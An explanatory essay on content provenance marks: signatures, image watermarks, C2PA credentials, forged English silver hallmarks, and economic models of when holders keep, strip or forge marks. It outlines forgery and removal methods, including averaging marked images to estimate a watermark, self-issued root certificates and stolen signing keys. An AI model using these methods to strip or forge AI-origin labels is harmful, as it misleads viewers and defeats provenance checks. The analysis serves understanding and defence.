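# Provenance marks that their holders have reasons to preserve

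## What a provenance mark is and the two ways to defeat it

A provenance mark is a sign attached to an item that gives its origin or history. Examples include the stamps on a silver spoon, a publisher's signature on software, and an "AI-generated" label under a video. People have relied on such marks for centuries to learn what the item alone doesn't show, such as who made it and whether anyone has changed it since. Much of the recent interest comes from image generators, whose output people often cannot tell from photographs. *Reject and Report* (2026), a study of watermark forgery, notes that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in machine-readable form.

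*AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) reviews 49 bills, laws and policy documents from the United States and the EU. The drafters mostly agreed that "content provenance" means information in a file or its metadata that lets someone verify where the file came from and what has happened to it. They disagreed about "watermarking", which some used for one particular technique and others for every way of tracing content. In the narrower technical sense, a watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself, for instance in the pixels of a picture.

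A picture of a flooded street might carry a mark identifying it as made by AI, or one identifying the camera that took it. Someone who generated the picture to start a rumour wants to remove the AI mark before posting it. A newspaper whose photographer took the picture wants to keep the camera mark, because it gives readers more reason to believe the picture.

The rumour-monger and the newspaper are both *holders* because each has the item and can keep, remove or fake its mark. The *issuer*, here the camera maker or the company behind the image generator, grants the mark or the key that makes it. The *verifier* checks the mark and treats the item differently because of it. A verifier might be a reader, an editor or a platform's upload filter, and without one nobody would have a reason to attack the mark.

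A holder can defeat a mark in two ways. *Removal* separates a genuine mark from the item it belongs to. *Forgery* puts a mark that verifiers accept on an item that should not have it. The forger can imitate the mark, steal the key, trick the issuer, or transfer a genuine mark from another item. How hard it is to move a mark depends on the *binding*, the link that ties the mark to one item.

*Forging Tree-Ring* (2026), which reproduces a forgery attack on a well-known image watermark, distinguishes removal from forgery by the errors they cause. Removal makes the verifier miss a picture that came from the marked source, while forgery makes it attribute to that source a picture the source never produced. Developers usually report how well their marks survive editing, but those results don't show whether the marks can be forged.

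### How a digital signature works

The camera mark would normally be a digital signature, a code made with a secret key that anyone can check and that fails if the signed data change. Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *MetaSeal*, outline the usual procedure, which for a photograph goes like this:

1. The camera runs the file through a hash function, a fixed recipe that reduces any file to a short string of bits (256 of them in the common SHA-256). Changing one pixel gives a completely different hash.
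2. The camera combines the hash with its secret key, a long number that never leaves the device. The result is the signature, and it travels with the file.
3. The secret key has a partner, the public key, which the camera maker can hand to everyone. A verifier computes the hash afresh from the file as received, then uses the public key to test whether the signature fits that hash.

If it fits, whoever controlled the secret key signed exactly this data. If anyone has altered a single byte of it, the test fails.

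The verifier still has only a number and doesn't know whose key it is. A certificate is a signed statement by a certificate authority that a public key belongs to a particular holder, such as a camera maker. A second authority may vouch for the first, and so on up to a "root" that the verifier's software trusts in advance. The whole chain depends on that root. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) created their own root with free software, issued themselves a signing certificate under it, and signed AI-generated images. The signatures were cryptographically valid, so a verifier has to check who vouches for the key as well as whether the signature is valid.

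A valid signature shows which key signed a record and that nobody has modified the record since, but not that the signed statement is true. Nemecek and colleagues stress that a record that claims human authorship can pass the check even if an AI model made every pixel.

All of this assumes that nobody can compute a signature without the secret key, and recent news is a reason not to take that for granted. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US security agencies announced on December 2, 2026 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The next day, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery but declined to name the algorithms, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin,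 2026). Outsiders therefore do not know whether any signature scheme is affected.

### How a watermark differs

A watermark is embedded in the picture itself, while a signature is usually stored in the file's metadata, which is easy to remove. Social media sites often delete metadata on upload, partly so that users don't reveal their location by accident.

Jacob Hoffman-Andrews of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, gave an example in *AI Watermarking Won't Curb Disinformation* (2024). Two green squares with the colour codes #93c47d and #93c57d look identical to a person, but a program can detect that they differ by one bit. A pattern of such bits, repeated across an image, survives cropping, but resizing or rotating the image will probably destroy it. Anyone who knows the trick can also destroy it by setting all the least significant bits to zero.

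Better watermarks withstand much more, because their detectors tolerate error. Nemecek and colleagues used Pixel Seal, a Meta watermark that hides a 256-bit message in an image. They counted the mark as present if the detector recovered more than 75% of the bits correctly, a threshold halfway between perfect recovery and the 50% expected by chance. The mark therefore still counts when nearly a quarter of the bits are wrong, whereas one wrong bit invalidates a signature. An unmarked image is very unlikely to pass by accident. If the bits read from it behave like coin tosses, 128 will match on average, and the threshold of 192 is eight standard deviations above that.

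Deliberate imitation is another matter. Zhou and colleagues describe a trade-off: the more altered versions of a picture a detector accepts, the more room a forger has. Many watermarks also put the same pattern into every image. An attacker who gets hold of $n$ marked images $I_w^i$ and their unmarked originals $I^i$ can estimate the pattern by averaging the differences,

$$\hat{w} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(I_w^i - I^i\right),$$

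and then add $\hat{w}$ to any picture at all. Where the watermark is a simple addition of this sort, the new picture may well pass as the output of a generator that had nothing to do with it. The binding is too weak.

A signature tied to a picture by an exact hash will not match a different picture, but it also will not match the same picture after a website has recompressed it. Content Credentials are signed records of a media file's origin and edits, made to the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Their specification includes "hard" bindings, which use an exact hash, and "soft" bindings, which use a fingerprint of how the picture looks or an embedded watermark. Soft bindings survive recompression, but an attacker can craft a different picture that matches the same fingerprint.

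For text, *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) deals with the conflict by narrowing what counts as forgery. Under the strict definition cryptographers use for signatures, a lightly edited copy that still passed the check would be a forgery, so the scheme aims to stop only forgeries that are far from anything the model wrote.

### Hard to forge or hard to remove

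In *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) tie these technical properties to the purpose of the mark. Traditional watermarks had to be hard to forge because they were signs of authenticity, whereas a mark of AI origin is a sign of *in*authenticity and has to be hard to remove. They write that AI watermarks are functionally the opposite of digital signatures, since a signature should break when someone alters the document and an AI watermark should survive considerable alteration.

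The flooded street fits this distinction, but the distinction has exceptions. Susser and colleagues acknowledge that in most current schemes the detector uses the same key as the generator, so anyone who has the detector can put the AI mark on new content. An attacker might do this to blame a company's model for a vile image, and a politician caught on camera might want the footage to carry an AI mark. For any mark that names a particular source, Zhou and colleagues consider forgery worse than removal, because removal only leaves the picture unattributed.

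Most of this disagreement disappears once we specify what the verifier wants to know. Removal is the bigger problem for a platform that wants to know whether a picture came from any AI system, but forgery matters more when an investigator wants to know whether one company's model made it.

Where removal is the worry, a lot depends on what the holder wants, and this is the heart of the EFF argument. A mark on AI images has to withstand people who know about it and want to be rid of it. For a signed mark on camera images, Hoffman-Andrews wrote, "there's no incentive to remove the mark". Publishers would want to keep it, because it helps them show that their pictures are real. He judged the camera approach "more workable" for that reason, though still "fiendishly complicated", since all the software that edits a photo has to preserve the chain of verification. He also set out which images each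 approach would mark:

| Kind of picture | Does an AI watermark cover it? | Does a signed camera record cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Made by an AI generator | Yes | No |
| Taken by a camera that signs its files | No | Yes |
| Any other picture | No | No |

The bottom row covers most images on the internet, which have neither mark. Most cameras will never produce the signed metadata, so its absence cannot show that a photograph is fake. The absence of an AI mark is also only weak evidence that an image is real. The "yes" in the top row depends on whoever runs the generator cooperating, and a state running a disinformation campaign can build its own generator and leave the mark out. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *Rethinking Visual Provenance* that even when verifiers find a mark, it does not establish that the depicted event happened.

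The columns have also come to overlap since 2024. OpenAI now pairs Content Credentials with a watermark on supported outputs, according to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), so an AI image can carry signed metadata as well. That metadata is no harder to strip than a newspaper's, and the person posting the image may have good reason to strip it. Susser and colleagues argue that to deter this, verifiers would have to treat a missing record as suspicious in itself, which only works if people attach records to everything, synthetic or not.

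The incentive argument applies only to removal. If a mark makes a picture more believable, people also have a reason to put it on pictures that don't deserve it. English silversmiths understood the equivalent point about marks on silver by the 1720s.

### Genuine marks on the wrong silver

A hallmark is a set of stamps that an assay office strikes into silver after testing the metal. Between 1720 and 1758, newly made English silver was taxed at sixpence an ounce. According to the Goldsmiths' Company Assay Office's *Antique Silver and the Law*, silversmiths soon realised they could cut the hallmarks out of one piece and set them into a new, usually heavier one. The new piece then looked properly marked, although nobody had paid the tax on it. The trade calls these pieces "duty dodgers".

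The Victoria and Albert Museum (V&A) in London owns one, a 1736 ewer from the workshop of Paul de Lamerie, the most celebrated silversmith of the period. It weighs 3.66 kilograms, or about 118 troy ounces, so the duty would have been a little under £3. According to the reconstruction in the V&A's *An A–Z of metalwork*, de Lamerie or one of his employees took a much smaller item, such as a watch-case, to be tested, paid the duty on that, then cut out the marks and fixed them under the base of the ewer.

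The ruse went undetected for two centuries, until the ewer was withdrawn from a sale at Christie's in 1943 after a complaint, and the removal of its foot exposed the transposed marks. According to the V&A's catalogue record, the Goldsmiths' Company seized the ewer the next year, ordered that it be marked as a modern piece, and kept the disc with the old hallmarks. David McKinley records in *The Background to "Duty Dodgers"* that de Lamerie had served on the committee the Company elected to draft a law against such frauds.

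The assay office had struck the marks with its own punches, so they were genuine and would have matched the official record. The binding between the marks and the object failed because it was solder. The Goldsmiths' Company Assay Office therefore tells dealers to look for excess solder around the marks, distorted metal, and marks that are in the wrong place or the wrong size for the object. Its experts also use radiography to find hidden patches.

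Some forgers copied the punch instead, which was similar to copying a secret key. Around 1730 to 1750, they pressed softened metal into genuine marks and used the result to stamp new silver.

McKinley notes that De Lamerie left some of his other plate unmarked, so he did not always choose to use even a useful mark. But the makers of duty dodgers wanted hallmarks on more silver than they had paid duty for. If honest holders keep the mark, what remains to be secured?

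## When a holder keeps, removes or forges a mark: a simple model

How much a mark's designer still has to secure depends on what each kind of holder stands to gain. Take an honest holder first, such as the newspaper with the flood photograph. Let $B$ be the benefit it gets when verifiers see the mark, and $C$ the cost of keeping the mark. That cost covers the effort of preserving the mark through editing, any private information it gives away, and any stigma it brings. The newspaper keeps the mark if

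$$B > C.$$

A mark that meets this condition for its honest holders is *incentive-aligned*. An "AI-generated" label on a rumour-monger's picture falls far short of it, because the label brings him a lot of stigma and no benefit. He removes the label if $C - B > R$, where $R$ is the effort or expense of removing it. *Tamper-resistance* is how hard it is for a holder to remove or alter a mark against the issuer's wishes, so a more tamper-resistant mark has a higher $R$. A designer who wants marks to stay on can raise $R$ or $B$.

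A forger does a different sum. Let $G$ be the gain from passing off an item with a false mark, $F$ the cost of forging it, $p$ the chance of getting caught and $L$ the loss if that happens. Forgery pays if

$$G > F + pL.$$

An *indifferent party* gains nothing from lawful or certified status, so $B$ is zero, and the expected penalty $pL$ is zero too. Examples are a propagandist whose followers never check marks and someone who forwards the flood picture to a family chat. Neither has a reason to forge a mark, but either will drop one if keeping it takes even one extra click. Making the mark more valuable to other people doesn't change an indifferent party's behavior, but tamper-resistance or software that preserves the mark by default might.

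### The premium that attracts honest holders also attracts forgers

Suppose a picture agency pays $100 for a photograph with a signed camera record and $70 for one without. The record therefore adds $30 to the price. Preserving it costs an ordinary photographer $5 in software and time, so she keeps it and gains $25. A colleague who covers protests worries that the record shows where he was and when. He would pay $40 to avoid that, so he strips the record and sells the photograph for $70.

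Someone with an AI-generated picture can also get $70 for it, or $100 with a forged mark. Suppose forging a mark costs $20, the agency catches one forgery in 50, and each one caught costs the forger $1,000 in fines and lost business. The expected penalty is $1,000/50 = $20 per forgery. This brings the expected cost of forging to $40, which is more than the $30 that the mark adds to the price.

Now the agency grows warier of unmarked pictures and cuts their price to $40, which doubles the premium for marked ones to $60. The protest photographer and the forger would each gain $20 a picture, so the photographer starts keeping his marks and the forger starts forging them. No premium can attract the photographer without also attracting the forger, because both switch at $40. To separate them, the agency would have to lower the photographer's cost, perhaps by letting him leave his location out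 of the record, or raise the forger's.

The forger's gain can also be much larger than the honest holder's. Both rely on the same trust in the mark, but a photographer with a real picture of a burning refinery earns at most the premium an agency will pay, while someone with a convincing fake might move the oil price and profit from the change.

$F$ is the cost of the cheapest way to get a false mark accepted, however strong the rest of the system is. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) rates forging a signed record outright as computationally infeasible under standard assumptions, so a forger will use another method, as the duty dodgers did when they soldered genuine hallmarks into other pieces.

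One such route is to steal a signing key, which the forger pays for once and can then use to sign any number of pictures. If the key costs $K$ and the forger signs $n$ pictures with it, then $F = K/n$. Suppose the key costs $10,000, the premium is the original $30 and the expected penalty is $20. Each picture leaves $10 towards the key, so the forger recovers its cost after 1,000 pictures. After 10,000 pictures, the key has cost $1 a picture. At the $60 premium, the forger recovers the cost after 250 pictures.

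The issuer's main defence is *revocation*, the withdrawal of a certificate so that verifiers should stop accepting marks made with it. If the agency catches one forgery in 50 and the issuer revokes the certificate at the first catch, the thief can use the key on about 50 pictures on average. The key alone then costs $200 a picture, far more than either premium. Key theft is profitable when forgeries are rarely caught, revocation is slow, or verifiers don't check for it.

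### When a mark separates honest holders from forgers

To be worth trusting, a mark must cost a forger more than it costs an honest holder. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out this requirement for hiring, where employers cannot see how productive applicants are but can see their education. In his numerical example, workers in Group I produce 1 and workers in Group II produce 2. Reaching education level $y$ costs $y$ for Group I and $y/2$ for Group II, including psychic costs as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least $y^*$ of education and 1 to everyone else.

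Members of Group I do best with no education if $1 > 2 - y^*$. Members of Group II do best to reach $y^*$ if $2 - y^*/2 > 1$. Both conditions hold when

$$1 < y^* < 2.$$

At $y^* = 1.5$, for example, a Group I worker would net 0.5 with the education and 1 without it, while a Group II worker would net 1.25 with it. The employer's belief that educated workers are more productive is correct, even though education makes no one in the example more productive. If education cost both groups the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

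McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, apply this reasoning to "human-made" labels. Let $\pi$ be the premium buyers pay for goods they believe a human made, $c_H$ what it costs a human producer to document that, and $c_A$ what it costs an AI producer to claim it falsely, including legal liability and damage to reputation. The label separates the two if

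$$c_A > \pi > c_H.$$

The picture agency's original prices satisfy this, with $40 > $30 > $5. At the $60 premium the left-hand inequality fails.

McGurk and Khachaturov expect $\pi$ to rise as AI output becomes more abundant, because verified human work becomes scarcer by comparison. They also see better mimicry lowering $c_A$, and both changes make the inequality harder to satisfy. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give another reason to expect a growing premium. They predict that as AI makes measurable work cheap, profits will move to what stays scarce, including cryptographic provenance. A growing premium would give honest holders more reason to keep their marks, but the condition could still fail if the cost of faking doesn't stay above the premium.

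McGurk and Khachaturov offer more reassurance on this point than their model supports. They write that the nature of the claim itself partly guarantees the condition, since an AI-made good cannot acquire a human-made label without defeating the claim. But this makes the label false without making it costly, and $c_A$ is a cost. To the objection that sellers can simulate authenticity, they reply that buyers at first rely on makers they know personally, and that certification bodies and trusted brokers emerge once mimicry outgrows this. That may happen, but the model doesn't ensure that certifiers emerge in time or keep up afterwards. The model also includes only human-made and AI-made goods, although McGurk and Khachaturov themselves expect most work to mix the two. A producer who used a little AI may be able to claim "human-made" at a much lower cost than one who used only AI.

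### What a verifier can infer from a missing mark

So far the agency has simply paid less for unmarked pictures. How much less it should pay depends on how many honest photographers use the mark.

Take 1,000 pictures, of which 100 are fake, and suppose for now that nobody forges marks. If a share $m$ of the genuine pictures carry one, Bayes' rule gives the chance that an unmarked picture is fake:

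$$P(\text{fake} \mid \text{unmarked}) = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9(1-m)}.$$

The numerator counts the fakes, all of them unmarked, and the denominator adds the genuine pictures without a mark.

| Share of genuine pictures with a mark | Genuine pictures without one | Fakes without one | Chance that an unmarked picture is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 891 | 100 | 10% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 18% |
| 90% | 90 | 100 | 53% |
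| 99% | 9 | 100 | 92% |

At 1% adoption, a verifier learns almost nothing from a missing mark, because the chance that the picture is fake barely rises from 10%. Even when half of all honest photographers sign, an unmarked picture is still probably genuine. The odds become even at about 89% adoption. At 99%, a missing mark is a strong warning, but nine genuine pictures in every 1,000 pictures would also be suspected, perhaps because their photographers had old cameras.

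A marked picture, by contrast, is certainly genuine as long as nobody forges marks, whether 1% of photographers sign or 99%. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) concludes that provenance can raise confidence in verified content even if most other content stays unlabelled, and suggests starting where authenticity matters most, such as with election information and official announcements. The formula gives another reason to start there, because it uses the adoption rate among pictures of the kind the verifier is looking at. If one election office signs everything it publishes, an unsigned notice in its name is suspicious even if little else on the internet is signed.

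A little forgery can make a mark useless when few genuine pictures carry one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures are fake, 1% of the genuine pictures carry a mark, and 1% of the fakes carry a forged one. Then nine genuine pictures and one fake are marked, so a marked picture is fake with probability 10%. Of the 990 unmarked pictures, 99 are fake, which is also 10%, so the mark doesn't help the verifier tell genuine pictures from fakes.

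Seeing a mark multiplies the odds that a picture is genuine by $m/g$, where $g$ is the share of fakes with a forged mark. With $m$ at 50% and $g$ still at 1%, there are 450 genuine marked pictures for every forged one, so the mark is excellent evidence. With $m$ at 1% and $g$ at 5%, a marked picture is fake 36% of the time, so the mark should make a verifier *more* suspicious. A new mark is therefore most fragile early on, when few honest holders have it and a handful of forgeries can ruin its value as evidence.

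### How adoption raises the forger's reward

These probabilities also explain the agency's premium. Suppose the agency pays $100 multiplied by the chance that a picture is genuine. While nobody forges the mark, marked pictures sell for $100, and unmarked ones sell for $90, $82, $47 and $8 in the four rows of the table. The premium in dollars therefore equals the percentage in the last column. A $30 premium corresponds to adoption of about 74%. A photographer gains more from using the mark when more of her colleagues use it.

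The forger's reward grows in the same way. If forging a mark costs $40 a picture, including the expected penalty, it starts to pay once adoption passes 83%. At 99% adoption the premium would be $92, and fakers would keep adding forged marks until it fell to about $40, when 91 of the 100 fakes would carry one. A marked picture would then be fake 9% of the time, almost as often as a picture picked at random. This is too pessimistic because it assumes that every faker can forge at the same cost, and many lack the skill or the contacts. Still, the 92% in the table holds only if forging costs more than $92.

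An honest photographer may be better off keeping a mark than removing it, yet worse off than if marks didn't exist. Without marks, the agency would pay $90 for every picture. At 99% adoption and with no forgery, a photographer who signs gets $100 and spends $5, which leaves her $5 better off than without marks. One who cannot sign gets $8 instead of $90. At 50% adoption, a photographer with privacy costs of $15 will keep the mark because the premium is $18, but he ends up with $85 instead of $90. Similarly, in Spence's model of job applicants, the less productive group is worse off than if nobody could signal, and the more productive group may be as well.

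### Why silence should count against the silent

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses boxes of apples to explain how a market might reach 99% adoption without anyone ordering it. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may write the number on the box, write something vaguer or write nothing, but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed seven and charged more. If there is no label, they should conclude that the box is empty. Any seller with apples in the box therefore does best to state the true number.

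The holders with the best news disclose it, which lowers the average among those who stay silent. The next best then disclose too, and so on until only the worst have a reason to stay silent. Economists call this *unravelling*. An edit history attached to a photograph could work this way, because a photographer who has only cropped a picture would rather show the history than let buyers suspect a composite.

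Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the result for a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but not misstate them. Let $\theta$ be the product's quality, $x$ what the salesman knows and $r(x)$ what he reports. He could always disclose everything, so whatever he reports must leave the buyer with at least as good an opinion of the product:

$$E[\theta \mid x] \le E[\theta \mid r(x)].$$

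Both sides equal the product's average quality when averaged over everything the salesman might know. If the right-hand side were larger in some cases, it would have to be smaller in others, which the inequality rules out. The two sides are therefore always equal, and the salesman never gains by hiding anything. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, an attitude Milgrom describes as "extreme skepticism".

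The proof works only if the buyer can detect concealment. In Milgrom's setting, the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Someone looking at an unmarked photograph cannot tell whether the photographer stripped the record, the camera never made one, or a website deleted it on upload. Both 1981 papers also assume that the seller cannot lie, which rules out forgery.

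Milgrom mentions another outcome, in which the buyer ignores whatever the salesman reports and the salesman reports nothing useful. He sets it aside as unnatural, because a buyer would be unlikely to ignore precise information that takes no effort to hear. This outcome is more plausible for a new provenance mark, because checking takes effort and a verifier who has rarely seen the mark has little reason to check it. If nobody checks, $B$ is zero and nobody has a reason to attach the mark.

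Later economists tried to explain why silence persists in practice. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises the two standard explanations. Disclosure may cost something, so holders with only modestly good news stay silent. Or the audience may be unsure whether the holder has any evidence, so a holder with bad news can pass for one with no evidence to show.

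Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, combine the two by giving each holder a private cost of disclosure that the audience can only guess at. A holder with no evidence simply has an infinite cost. In their model, the manager of a company knows its value $x$ and the cost $c$ of revealing it, and discloses if $x - c$ is at least the price investors would pay after silence. That price, $P(\emptyset)$, must in turn match what silent companies are worth on average:

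$$P(\emptyset) = E(x \mid x < P(\emptyset) + c).$$

Under the same rule, a photographer signs when $100 minus the cost of signing exceeds the price of an unmarked picture, which is again the condition $B > C$. Signing costs the newspaper a few dollars and the protest photographer $40, and the cost is infinite for someone whose phone cannot sign. A missing mark therefore means something different in each case, but the agency sees only an unmarked picture and cannot tell the cases apart.

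Bertomeu and colleagues show that costs alone don't always stop the unravelling. If very bad outcomes are common enough, audiences can rate silent holders so low that even holders with mediocre news disclose despite the cost. Similarly, if enough unmarked pictures are bad fakes, photographers with moderate costs could decide to sign, but this won't help the owner of the old phone. When Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to managers' earnings forecasts, they found that disclosure costs were high on average and varied widely.

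### Whether people draw the inference

All of this assumes that verifiers follow Bayes' rule. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple laboratory game. A sender had private information and could disclose or withhold it, and a receiver had to act knowing only what the sender disclosed. The researchers also asked both players what they believed about each other.

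Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so silence was a sign of unfavourable information. But many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence, at least without repeated feedback. On average, senders' expectations of how receivers would act were accurate, and how much they withheld was closely related to those expectations.

Spence's employers eventually find out how productive their workers are and can correct their beliefs. Someone who shares a fake picture of a flood may never learn that it was fake, and so may keep trusting unmarked pictures. Suppose that 99% of genuine pictures carry a mark, but buyers assume that an unmarked picture has the same 10% chance of being fake as any other. An unmarked picture then sells for $90, instead of the $8 it would sell for if buyers took the missing mark into account, and the premium for a mark falls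 from $92 to $10. A photographer for whom the mark has a privacy cost of $15 will remove it. Fakers won't forge the mark, because a forgery costs $40 and would raise the price by only $10.

Warning labels produce a related error. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier findings that when only some items carry a warning, people find the unlabelled ones more credible, even after researchers explain the labelling policy. With signed records, a missing record should instead make a picture *less* credible. A platform that uses both kinds of mark is asking readers to be suspicious of an unmarked picture while the warnings on other pictures encourage them to trust it.

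## Labels on AI-generated content, which holders want to remove

An "AI-generated" label rarely helps the person who posts a picture, and it can make their audience trust them less. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) used 13 experiments to measure how much trust people lose when they disclose that they used AI. The tasks included writing messages, analysing data and making art, and the people disclosing included supervisors, subordinates and professors.

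*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes research with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their adverts disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust fell even when people disclosing AI use explained that it had only proofread the work, or that a human had reviewed the output.

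Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, even though mandatory disclosure reveals nothing about a person's choice to disclose. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss to people seeing AI use as a less legitimate way to do the job, a view that mandatory disclosure doesn't change. The loss was smaller, but still present, among participants who liked technology and thought AI accurate. It was larger when a third party exposed the AI use, so people who conceal it risk losing more trust than if they had disclosed it.

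Disclosing AI use doesn't always reduce trust. In *LLM or Human?*, a 2026 experiment with research summaries, disclosure raised trust and quality ratings. Scientists increasingly expect such disclosure, and readers who didn't know who had written a summary focused on looking for signs of AI, such as the word "delve". *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) notes that results in advertising are mixed, and that the studies it reviews all used American, Dutch or British samples. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) summarises earlier work on news, which found that readers trusted articles with an AI label less, even when they rated them accurate and fair. Listing the article's sources reduced the effect.

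Labels also change what people believe about the news. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people to judge news posts that paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. The labels made people less likely to believe false claims with AI images, as lawmakers hope. But because people treated a label about the image's origin as a judgment on whether the claim was true, they also became more likely to believe false claims with human-made images and more hesitant about true claims with labelled AI images.

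The last of these effects matters most in a holder's decision whether to keep the label. A charity that illustrates an accurate famine report with a labelled AI picture will convince fewer readers than if it had left the label off. So honest holders also have a reason to remove the label.

### The choice between labelling and concealing

In *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026) model how creators on a platform such as YouTube choose whether to disclose their use of AI. A creator can make a piece by hand, with quality 1 and cost $c$, or with AI, with quality $v$ and a lower cost $\delta c$. Viewers who know a piece is AI-made value it at only $fv$, where $f$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the creator's audience. The platform keeps a share $r$ of the revenue.

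If the platform requires labels, a creator who uses AI can still conceal it. The platform's detector catches the concealment with probability $\beta$. Viewers then mark the piece down by a further factor $k$, and the platform imposes a penalty $p$. The creator's payoffs are

$$\text{label: } (1-r)fv - \delta c$$

$$\text{conceal: } (1-r)\left[\beta(fkv - p) + (1-\beta)v\right] - \delta c$$

$$\text{no AI: } 1 - r - c.$$

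Labelling brings the viewers' discount for certain, while concealing brings either no discount or a bigger one. The production cost is the same in both cases, so a creator who uses AI prefers to label it if

$$f \ge \frac{(1-\beta)v - \beta p}{v(1-\beta k)}.$$

Wu and colleagues illustrate the model with a detector that is right 60% of the time and with $k = 0.8$. With no penalty, the right-hand side is 0.4/0.52, or 0.77, so a creator will label only if the audience values labelled AI work at 77% or more of what it would pay for the same work unlabelled. With a detector that is right 90% of the time, the threshold falls to 36%. Tamper-resistance encourages labelling because a watermark that is harder to remove helps the detector catch creators who hide their use of AI.

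If revenue fell by the same 16% to 20% as trust did in the experiments, $f$ would be 0.80 to 0.84, and creators would label even with the weaker detector and no penalty. That assumption is doubtful, since trust in a professor's grading is very different from revenue on a video. But Wu and colleagues assume much more hostile audiences, with $f$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average creator loses half the value of a piece by labelling it.

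The platform decides whether to require labels, and it sets the penalty to maximise its own revenue. Without a labelling rule, it labels only what its detector catches. The table applies the model's formulas to the same example, with a 30% commission, $c = 0.5$ and AI that halves the cost of production. Revenue is scaled so that a platform with only human-made work earns 100.

| Quality of AI work (human work = 1) | Creators using AI, without and with the rule | Platform revenue, without and with the rule |
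|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0%, 0% | 100, 100 |
| 1.2 | 77%, 46% | 94, 96 |
| 1.5 | 95%, 68% | 107, 105 |
| 2.2 | 100%, 100% | 154, 144 |

When AI quality is 0.6, nobody uses AI, so the rule makes no difference. At 1.2, the platform earns less than it would without AI, even though the AI work is better. Creators switch because AI is cheap, viewers discount the work when they learn how it was made, and the platform gets no share of the cost savings. A labelling rule helps here because creators with hostile audiences go back to making things by hand. Above about 1.36, the rule costs the platform money because it discourages or devalues work that viewers would have enjoyed. By 2.2, the platform does best with a penalty of zero.

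The cost saving from using AI also has to be moderate. For AI work of quality 1.2, the rule is worthwhile only if the work costs between about 9% and 72% as much to make as human work.

Creators lose in every case where the rule has any effect. At a quality of 1.2, the platform gains just under 3%, while creators' combined profit falls by about 17%. Wu and colleagues therefore doubt that platforms can rely on self-disclosure in the long run. The rule gets creators to label their work only by making concealment worse for them, so they will stop labeling when detection weakens.

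The model also assumes that when the detector wrongly flags human work, the creator can appeal at no cost and always wins, a remedy that photographers on Instagram did not have.

### AI labels on real photographs

In May 2024 Meta began putting a "Made with AI" label on Facebook and Instagram pictures whose metadata contained a standard signal of AI use. Photographers who had used Adobe's AI tools for small repairs, such as removing a speck of dust, found the same label on their work as on fully generated images. Many complained publicly, including the former White House photographer Pete Souza, who could not switch the label off on one of his posts.

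Meta changed the label's wording to "AI info" in July 2024, acknowledging that labels based on these signals had not always matched what people expected. In September it moved the label into a menu for pictures only edited with AI, but kept it visible on fully generated ones.

A signed edit record tends to make a photograph more credible to a picture editor, but on Instagram the same record could make it look fake. A photographer who earns an extra $30 from the record at an agency may therefore keep it on the copy she sells and strip it from the copy she posts. Whether a mark is incentive-aligned depends on how verifiers use it, and a platform can change that overnight without altering the mark.

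The problem has continued since Meta's changes. *Když fotíte realitu a sociální síť vidí AI*, Vít's Czech article on Content Credentials, describes photographs from Google's Pixel phones that received an AI label on X although their owners had only pressed the shutter. Modern phones merge several exposures, reduce noise and sharpen detail, often with software that could fairly be called AI. The credentials can describe these steps precisely, but the platform reduces that description to a few words.

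For *Unspectacular Feed*, LeeYouk (2026) interviewed a magazine creator who used an AI tool to extend pictures to fit a page layout. The creator considered this a minor adjustment and had not disclosed it, fearing that viewers would assume the whole post was AI-generated and scroll past. Another artist described a backlash against a colleague who had used AI only to adjust the colours of an animation.

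Platforms also fail to label much of the AI-generated content they look for. LeeYouk cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which only 61% of test uploads with standard AI signals received a label. The platforms often stripped the signals after upload. They had labeled 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified in the audit.

### How hard a watermark can be to remove

A watermark can survive an upload that deletes the metadata. How well it can survive a determined attacker is a separate question, and there is a theorem about it. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can erase it without noticeably lowering the quality of the content. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

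1. The attacker can judge whether an altered output is still as good as the original.
2. The attacker can make changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and enough such changes can lead to any of a wide range of good outputs.

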